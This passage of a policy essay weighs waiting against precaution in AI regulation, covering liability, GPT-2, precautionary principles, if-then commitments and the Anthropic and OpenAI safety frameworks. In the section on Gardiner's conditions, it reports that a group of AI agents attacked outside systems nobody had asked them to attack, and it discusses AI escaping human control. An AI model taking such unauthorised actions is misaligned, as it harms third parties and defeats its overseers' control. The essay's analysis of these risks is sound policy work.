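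The comparison makes waiting look safer than it may be. Astronomers knew the asteroid would arrive in seven years, and observing it did not increase the danger. Some evidence about AI comes only from using it, which is also how the harm would occur. Even so, a 2% risk was enough to justify more observation, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour gathering evidence about AI now, while waiting to restrict it. They support research into how attackers use AI, transparency requirements, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. They also want governments to prepare to change course if AI stops behaving like a normal technology.

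They also do not mean their argument to excuse inaction on harms that have already appeared. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### GPT-2 as a false alarm

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the standard example of an AI system whose feared harms did not follow. It could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such a model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. The company released only a much smaller version, calling this an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without providing evidence.

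OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. The evidence it gathered during this period was mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A research centre on extremism showed that it could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. But when the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

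The GPT-2 episode came up again in 2026, after Anthropic held back Claude Mythos as too dangerous for the public and later sold access to a version with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus presented this as a repeat of 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* disagreed, because Mythos had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers, whereas OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 had been mostly hypothetical.

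The case of GPT-2 shows that a dangerous-looking ability is weak evidence of harm, and that a developer's alarm is not proof of danger. The model could write convincing falsehoods, but a propagandist also needs an audience and a reason to prefer a machine to cheap human writers.

The fear of misuse may not have been groundless. OpenAI looked for misuse mostly before the full model was public, although smaller versions were available and more than five groups had told the company that they had built their own copies. Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in 1,000 came from the model, it would flag 950 of the model's posts and 49,950 human posts in every million. Fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be the model's. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of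 every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

GPT-2 is even weaker evidence against early regulation. OpenAI voluntarily delayed releasing the full model for nine months. There was no law to repeal, and the delay seems to have had few downsides. Anyone who thinks the alarm was false could reasonably conclude that a short, voluntary delay does little harm even when it is unnecessary.

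### When lawsuits are enough

Waiting is safer if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. Kretschmer and colleagues want to regulate AI mainly through liability, because it would push companies to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach of the law. They would divide responsibility between the developer and the business using the system according to where the fault arose.

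Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed when this kind of deterrence is sufficient in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts act only after an injury while a regulator has to supervise everyone. But it deters too little when the harm could exceed what the company owns, or when the company may escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that society often needs both.

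Liability does well on these tests when, say, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The victim knows who caused the injury, and the manufacturer knows how the car works and can afford the damages.

It does much worse with a diffuse harm. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that raises its users' risk of a mental health crisis by a tenth. The developer knows the product best and could compensate any one victim. But of every 1,100 users who have a crisis, 1,000 would have had one anyway. If R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, the chance that it caused a particular crisis is

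(R − 1)/R = 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. A claimant relying only on statistics would have to show that the chatbot more than doubled the risk (R above 2). If R is lower, every such claimant could lose, even if the chatbot caused 100,000 crises a year. Records of a conversation may help prove an individual claim, for example if the chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, but most victims of a small average effect would have no such proof.

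In a catastrophe, the main problem with liability is that the company may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though the benefit to society would be ten times as large. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers would have no past claims to base prices on and would probably limit what they covered. If terrorists had used several models, victims might also be unable to prove which one made the attack possible. The developer may know its model better than any official does, but a government may know more about pathogens and about who wants to use them. Liability's lower running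 costs are a small advantage when there are only a few frontier developers to supervise.

Liability can also suppress evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice may learn less about its own risks, and the government will have less evidence when it decides to act. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to rules made in advance, but they put resilience first, citing uncertainty about causes and the danger of discouraging useful technology.

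### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

The main criticism of waiting, made by Casper and colleagues, is that a high standard of proof neglects risks that are hard to measure, have no precedent or are known mainly to companies. Researchers can easily count a language model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, for instance, but they find it much harder to measure the subtler associations that remain after training has removed those statements. The space shuttle Challenger's record looked good after nine flights, but it was destroyed during its tenth launch, in 1986. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

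Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay" strategy, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Industries facing regulation have funded favourable research, emphasised disagreement among scientists and asked governments to wait for more evidence.

In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused the disease in men. In 1965 a cancer doctor was still telling Congress that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Congress required the first federal warning labels that year, 15 years after the main studies. It ended cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, and gave the Food and Drug Administration general power to regulate tobacco products in 2009, 59 years after the studies. S. J. Green,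 a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The delay over fossil fuels was similar. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide from burning them could change the climate. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and scientists at the oil company Exxon soon made similar projections. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and agreed binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Protocol took effect in 2005, 26 years after the Academy's estimate, and the United States never ratified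 it.

A defender of waiting can reply that the tobacco companies' bad faith does not make today's demand for evidence wrong. People can use a good argument dishonestly, and many who make this one have no AI company to protect. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating its supporters as a single group. The historical examples are also selective, since few people remember the times when an industry asked for more evidence and the feared harm never came.

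Evidence that tobacco and fossil fuels were harmful already existed when people called for delay. By 1965 Congress had the Surgeon General's report, and anyone who asked it to wait was asking it to disregard a large body of research. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The tobacco comparison fits better when an AI company has records of harm that it does not share.

The reply does not address the problem of bias. An honest official who demands strong evidence will still act sooner on harms that are easy to count than on harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone rules on what companies may do with AI, but not rules on how companies test, document and report their work. They list 15 policy goals of the latter kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor support several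 of the same measures. The burden of proof that Thierer places on critics is harder to reconcile with either position, because critics can hardly make a compelling case about a system when its developer holds most of the evidence.

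## The case for acting before proof

Advocates of precaution would lighten the burden of proof that Thierer places on critics, or shift it to the developer. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about the precautionary principle for decades. It has several versions, and people who reject one may accept another.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This removes one excuse for inaction but does not oblige a government to do anything in particular. Officials can still decide that the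 damage would be minor or that the remedy costs too much.

The standard strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote. It calls for precautionary measures against any "threats of harm to human health or the environment", even where science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible, and the measures no longer have to be cost-effective. The statement puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

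The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, the 2025 laboratory trial did not establish whether language models gave novices in biology modest help or none. Thierer's rule would leave the models on the market because nobody had shown serious harm, while the Wingspread rule would keep them off because nobody had shown that they were safe.

### Sunstein's objection and two repairs

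The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the strong version in his 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that it forbids every option, because inaction carries risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while they wait for useful ones. A principle that rules out any action that threatens harm would therefore rule out both approving the drug quickly and testing it for longer. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and ignore the rest. He accepted the weak version, which he considered obviously true and useful mainly against interest groups that demand conclusive proof.

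The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to certain cases. He started from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that carrying on with AI development is worth 100 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, while slowing down is worth 90 and 50. Maximin compares −1,000 with 50 and chooses to slow down. Someone who knew the probability p of danger could compare the expected values instead, and would carry on if

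100(1 − p) − 1,000p > 90(1 − p) + 50p,

which is true when p is below about 0.9%.

Maximin would still favor slowing down if the 100 were a million, which seems absurd. The political philosopher John Rawls had therefore argued that the rule makes sense only when people lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and reject options that could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adopted these conditions and added that the threats must be realistic, so that people cannot invoke the principle against just any disaster they can imagine.

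Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, kept a wider principle but required precautions to be proportional, which he divides into consistency and efficiency in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). To be consistent, people must apply the same standard of evidence and harm to the precaution as to the danger. They cannot justify a precaution by a standard so loose that it would also rule that precaution out. To be efficient, they must choose the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel replies to Sunstein that a principle with a fixed standard does not forbid everything. For instance, there may be a credible mechanism by which carbon emissions lead to catastrophe, but no equally credible one by which a gradual carbon tax does.

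### Does advanced AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

A catastrophe in which an AI system escapes human control meets the condition about probabilities, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Even people at the same company can sound far apart on the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. The month before, Anthropic had rated the risk of its own models getting out of control as "low", up from "very low". The two judgments cover different periods and different systems, but neither is based on a record of similar events. AI-assisted fraud does not meet the condition, because banks and police have records they can use to estimate its probability.

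People disagree more about whether the threat is realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor call it speculative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to an incident that July in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He acknowledges that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident makes part of the feared path credible, since agents did cooperate in an unauthorised attack, but it does not show that they could hold out against people trying to stop them. It still seems enough for Gardiner's purpose, because requiring a demonstration of the whole path would rule out every catastrophe that has not already happened.

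Human extinction is an outcome people cannot accept, but maximin supports the cautious option only if that option avoids it. If one country stops and another builds the same dangerous system, the worst outcome in the example is still −1,000, so maximin gives the first country no reason to stop. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt by one country much less strongly than a halt by all of them.

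The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the potential gains. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone with one of those diseases would care a great deal. A ban lasting decades would be hard to justify on Gardiner's terms, except to people who think nothing could compensate for a risk of extinction. A delay of a few months is easier to defend, since people could keep using existing models and would lose only a few months of further improvement. Gardiner's principle therefore supports short delays and mandatory safeguards for frontier models well, but whether it supports a long halt is more doubtful.

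### When delay multiplies the harm

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for acting early when harm can spread between systems. If products that share a flawed model are connected to power or water systems, a failure can pass from one system to the next. The harm from delay is then "often multiplicative", while the burden of early safeguards is "often linear and additive". They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before the infection has spread, when officials know least about it. Waiting for better evidence may therefore weaken the case for a drastic measure, because by then the measure no longer works.

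The difference can be very large. Suppose a harm starts at D₀ and doubles every d weeks, and people would take t weeks to notice and stop it. Safeguards costing c per week would prevent it entirely. If the harm has a probability p of occurring, safeguards are worth their cost when

p × D₀ × 2^(t/d) > c × t.

Suppose a harm would start at $1 million and double every week, and safeguards against it cost $5 million a week. If people needed five weeks to stop the harm, it would reach $32 million and the safeguards would cost $25 million, so the safeguards would be worth the money only if the harm were at least 78% likely. If people needed ten weeks, the harm would reach about $1 billion, and a 5% probability would be enough to justify the safeguards. At fifteen weeks, 0.23% would be enough. If the harm grew by only $1 million a week, it would reach $10 million after ten weeks, and spending $50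 million on safeguards would be a waste even if the harm were certain.

The argument therefore applies only to some AI risks. Malicious software that copies itself is a good example, at least until the software runs out of computers to infect. The argument mostly doesn't apply to the mental health effects of chatbots, because one user's crisis does not usually cause another's, so the total rises roughly in line with the number of users. Waiting for better evidence is also much less dangerous if a later remedy would still work, as when a company can switch off a faulty model everywhere in an hour. Safeguards may cause compounding harms of their own if they delay research that would have sped up further research.

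Kolt and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They expect less severe risks from AI systems with few connections to others, and they leave testing the argument in specific settings to future work. Their evidence comes from pandemics and the study of networks, since nobody has measured these growth rates for AI. Their practical advice is fairly modest. A regulator might tighten safety standards when interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, indicate a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report.

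### Swine flu and the search for false alarms

American health officials acted on this kind of reasoning in 1976, and the epidemic they feared never came. Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials vaccinated 40 million of about 200 million Americans, and the programme led to some deaths.

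The decision may still have been reasonable at the time. The programme had a budget of $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of that cost, the spending was justified as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. If it could have prevented only half, the chance had to be above about 7%. This calculation leaves out the harm from the vaccine, which a more cautious plan might have avoided. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. The head of the Center for Disease Control reportedly thought that distributing the doses would take too long.

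Hansen and Tickner's chapter appeared in a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency (EEA), the European Union's environmental information body. The EEA's first volume on the subject, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), described 14 hazards, including asbestos, for which nobody acted on early warnings. Its editors argued that governments find prevention hard because its costs are immediate and fall on identifiable groups, whereas the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. They also asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they considered suitable.

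For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, some of them from industry and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. To count a case as genuine, they required that regulators had acted against a suspected risk, and that later science gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not there. Only four cases qualified:

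- the swine flu programme;
- a 1977 American rule requiring labels on the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer;
- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs;
- a 1971 decision by the US Department of Agriculture to have farmers plant more corn, in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. For another third, such as long-term use of mobile phones, scientists had not reached a firm conclusion. In most of the others, regulators had never acted or the critics had looked at only one of several risks. A few involved trade-offs between risks. Nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism, so in 1978 American officials ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound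 that blocks the reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of these carcinogens.

Hansen and Tickner's figures cannot establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The 88 cases were examples that critics of regulation had chosen to publicise, and most came from four works. Estimating how often precaution is mistaken would require something like a random sample of precautionary rules, including the many that were never publicised. Their strict definition of a false alarm also keeps the count low. If half of the unresolved cases eventually prove harmless, the number of false alarms will rise from four to almost twenty. Some cases may never be resolved, because a ban prevents people from gathering evidence about the product in use. The 14 missed warnings in the first volume are also unrepresentative, since the editors picked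 well-known disasters.

The review is more convincing as a check on the critics' examples, most of which do not hold up. It offers little guidance on stopping a technology altogether, since two of its four false alarms, swine flu and corn, were programmes that expanded an activity rather than restricting one.

### Approval, bans and a moratorium

The closest AI equivalent to the Wingspread rule would be approval before release, as with new medicines. A developer could not sell a frontier model until it had shown a public authority that the risks were acceptable. Even tests that find no failures cannot show that the risks are zero, so the authority would have to decide what failure rate to accept for each kind of harm and what evidence would be enough.

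Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, proposes a weaker measure that would let the government block the release, and even the training or internal use, of models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Developers could still proceed unless officials found a model too dangerous, so officials would still bear much of the burden of proof. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power, although he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgment calls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required tests and risk reports would constrain companies much, because a company that wanted to game them probably could.

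Governments can also ban particular uses. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some, such as scoring people on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks rival countries could most easily agree to ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. Such bans easily meet Gardiner's condition about gains, since hardly anyone benefits from the banned use. But they don't address systems that behave dangerously without being asked to.

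A moratorium would cover that risk as well. In March 2023 an open letter whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. Researchers in AI ethics, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and neglected the misuse of existing AI. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models would be far more informative.

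Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

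### Pacing the frontier

Slowing development would give evidence and safety research time to catch up, without stopping progress. Amodei's September essay links this goal to an open letter of July 2026 called *Pacing the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the July incident made him worry about what more capable agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

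His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support because the law makes some kinds of coordination among competitors difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

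In November he proposed something more specific, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay research automation by about two weeks and white-collar automation by about four. These estimates are uncertain, and the model behind them generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay to research automation is roughly one waiting period in total, presumably because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

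Two months is at most a sixth of the time Amodei says he wants, and much shorter than the laboratory trial in biology, which took almost eight months. A wait that long might give evaluators time to finish testing a new model, but not to study its effects on people. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares pacing to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon when one should stop the car. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell how close the danger is, but slowing down helps more if tests give some warning.

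Other critics distrust pacing because of who is proposing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A government that shared these suspicions could still adopt pacing, but it would have to set the speed itself and enforce it on Anthropic too.

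### Lost benefits and the race with China

Amodei takes the loss of benefits from delay seriously, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a year later would mean about six million more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, but people should accept the delay if they put the risk at several per cent and think a year of safety research would remove even a small part of it, and reject it if they think the risk is close to zero or that companies would waste the year.

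President Trump answered Amodei's essay with the argument about international competition from his AI Action Plan, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Amodei replies that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up relatively little. He would protect the American lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by strengthening protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures make his plan harder to carry out, because it asks China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold back its industry. China's foreign ministry rejected the restrictions and called for cooperation instead of confrontation.

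In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks how a slight advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Under Steel's test of consistency, people who dismiss loss of control as speculative should apply the same standard to the claim that a short delay would hand China decisive power.

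A longer halt is harder to defend because rivals could use it to catch up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country.

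## The case for staged release and agreed thresholds

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on what a developer should do if a particular danger appears. Supporters of staged release want to agree on those responses in advance and to widen access to a new model only as evidence comes in. A developer would need more proof as more people were exposed to the model.

### Drug trials as a model

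Medicine has worked this way for decades. In the United States, a company usually first gives a new drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose (phase 1). It then tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it works (phase 2), and on about 300 to 3,000 to confirm the benefit and look for less common side effects (phase 3). Before each trial, the company states what it will measure, and there is often an independent committee that can recommend stopping early if the drug seems to be harming patients. The Food and Drug Administration then decides whether to approve the drug, and monitoring continues after approval (phase 4).

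Monitoring is necessary because even phase 3 trials can be too small to detect rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients suffers a side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000. Other harms take years to show. Millions of people had taken the painkiller Vioxx before Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

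The logic applies well to accidental harms from AI. In the earlier example, a harm occurs once in a million conversations. If 100,000 people get early access and each holds 30 conversations in a month, the harm will occur about three times. If a billion people got the model at once, it would occur about 30,000 times in the same month. Staged release lets the developer learn of the problem after a ten-thousandth of the damage, provided that someone recognises the three cases as harms caused by the model.

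The comparison with drug trials works less well for deliberate misuse. Patients in a trial mostly risk their own health and have agreed to do so, whereas someone who uses AI to write malicious software harms people who have not agreed to the risk. Patients in phase 3 also roughly resemble those who will take the drug later, but AI developers tend to give early access to organisations they trust. This makes the first stage safer but reveals little about what criminals will try.

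A drug also stays the same from one phase to the next, whereas an AI company may change its model, tools and filters every few weeks, as happened during the biology trial of 2025. The company would have to decide which changes called for a new trial. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use to judge it against. Governments could remove the remaining difference, which is that a public agency decides whether a drug goes on sale, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model.

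### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky explained if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developer promises certain protections if a model has a certain capability, and promises to delay deployment or development until those protections are ready. Companies can make such promises voluntarily, and regulators could later enforce them.

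Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. His threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would reach the tripwire if it gave this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only in a form that would reliably keep determined attackers from getting such help. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Under Karnofsky's proposal, a developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

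Nobody can test for this ability directly, because that would mean making the weapon. Researchers can run a laboratory trial with a harmless organism, similar to the one Hong and colleagues later ran. They can have a human expert stand in for the AI, to learn where novices most need help. Or they can ask the model questions about biology, which is by far the quickest method. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but a good score doesn't show that a model has the ability. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety buffer, with the protections taking effect when a model seems close to the tripwire.

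The approach appeals to people who disagree about how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks it is imminent can expect the promise to bring protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never come can expect the promise to require little more than testing. They still have to agree on how bad the harm would be and what protections would be enough, but those questions are easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

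The approach does not suit every risk. The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that harms which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that society may have to notice them and react. Similarly, OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A slow effect of chatbots on mental health would probably fail the last test even if it harmed many people.

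### Where the alarm must sit

A threshold is useful only if developers reach it early enough to build the protections. Suppose that a measure of capability doubles every d months, that danger begins when it reaches a level D, and that safeguards take L months to build. L months before the danger begins, the measure stands at

D × 2^(−L/d).

The alarm has to sound at or below that level. If d is 4 months and L is 12 months, the measure doubles three times while engineers build the safeguards, so the alarm must sound at one eighth of the dangerous level. If d is 7 months, it must sound at about three tenths. The UN panel cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of software tasks AI can complete. If danger began with tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, the alarm would have to sound at 5-hour tasks if the length doubled every four months, and at about 12-hour tasks if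 it doubled every seven.

If a test may understate a model's ability by a factor of two, the developer must halve the alarm level, to one sixteenth at the faster rate or about 0.15 at the slower one. If the test is accurate, work then starts one doubling time earlier than necessary. If the test overstates the ability by a factor of two, work starts two doubling times too early, which is 20 months before the danger at the faster rate and 26 months at the slower one, instead of 12.

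Gaps between tests have a similar effect, because a model can pass the alarm level the day after a test. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. With d at 4 and L at 12, that change would lower the necessary alarm level from about 1/13 of the dangerous level to about 1/23. Allowing for a twofold error as well would lower it to about 1/45.

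A developer that underestimates the speed of progress will also have less time to prepare than it planned for. If it expects a doubling every seven months, setting its alarm at three tenths of the threshold should give it about twelve months' warning. If the doubling actually takes four months, it will have less than seven.

Companies have struggled with this calculation. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how far it had scaled up its models. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. The formula above also assumes smooth improvement, and it requires knowing the dangerous level, which is unknown for most risks.

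An alarm set very low will often sound for models that pose no danger, which is a good reason to require little of developers at first. At one sixteenth of the dangerous level, a developer could start building safeguards without holding anything back. It could also do some of that work before the alarm sounds. If the safeguards then took only three months to finish, the alarm could be set at about 59% of the dangerous level, even with a doubling every four months. Spending money on safeguards early therefore reduces both false alarms and missed warnings.

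### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

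The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic thinks developers of AI that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons should be able to resist even well-resourced attackers. For its own part, it promises to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence over safety. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

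Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation. It must have, or be about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If safeguards took twelve months and the lead lasted three, Anthropic would delay for about three months. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

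Anthropic has replaced fixed safety levels with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the board's members.

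OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise.

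Under the first version of these rules, from 2023, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that it still rated critical after adding safeguards. OpenAI now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more room for judgment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the rules again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

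### Three restricted or precautionary releases

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company treated it as High risk in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took these precautions because, in its own judgment, it could no longer confidently rule this out.

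Hong and colleagues' trial, which ran that summer with other leading models, suggests that OpenAI's precaution may not have been needed to guard against beginners. The precaution was a fairly small burden on customers, who could still use the product and lost mainly some answers about biology.

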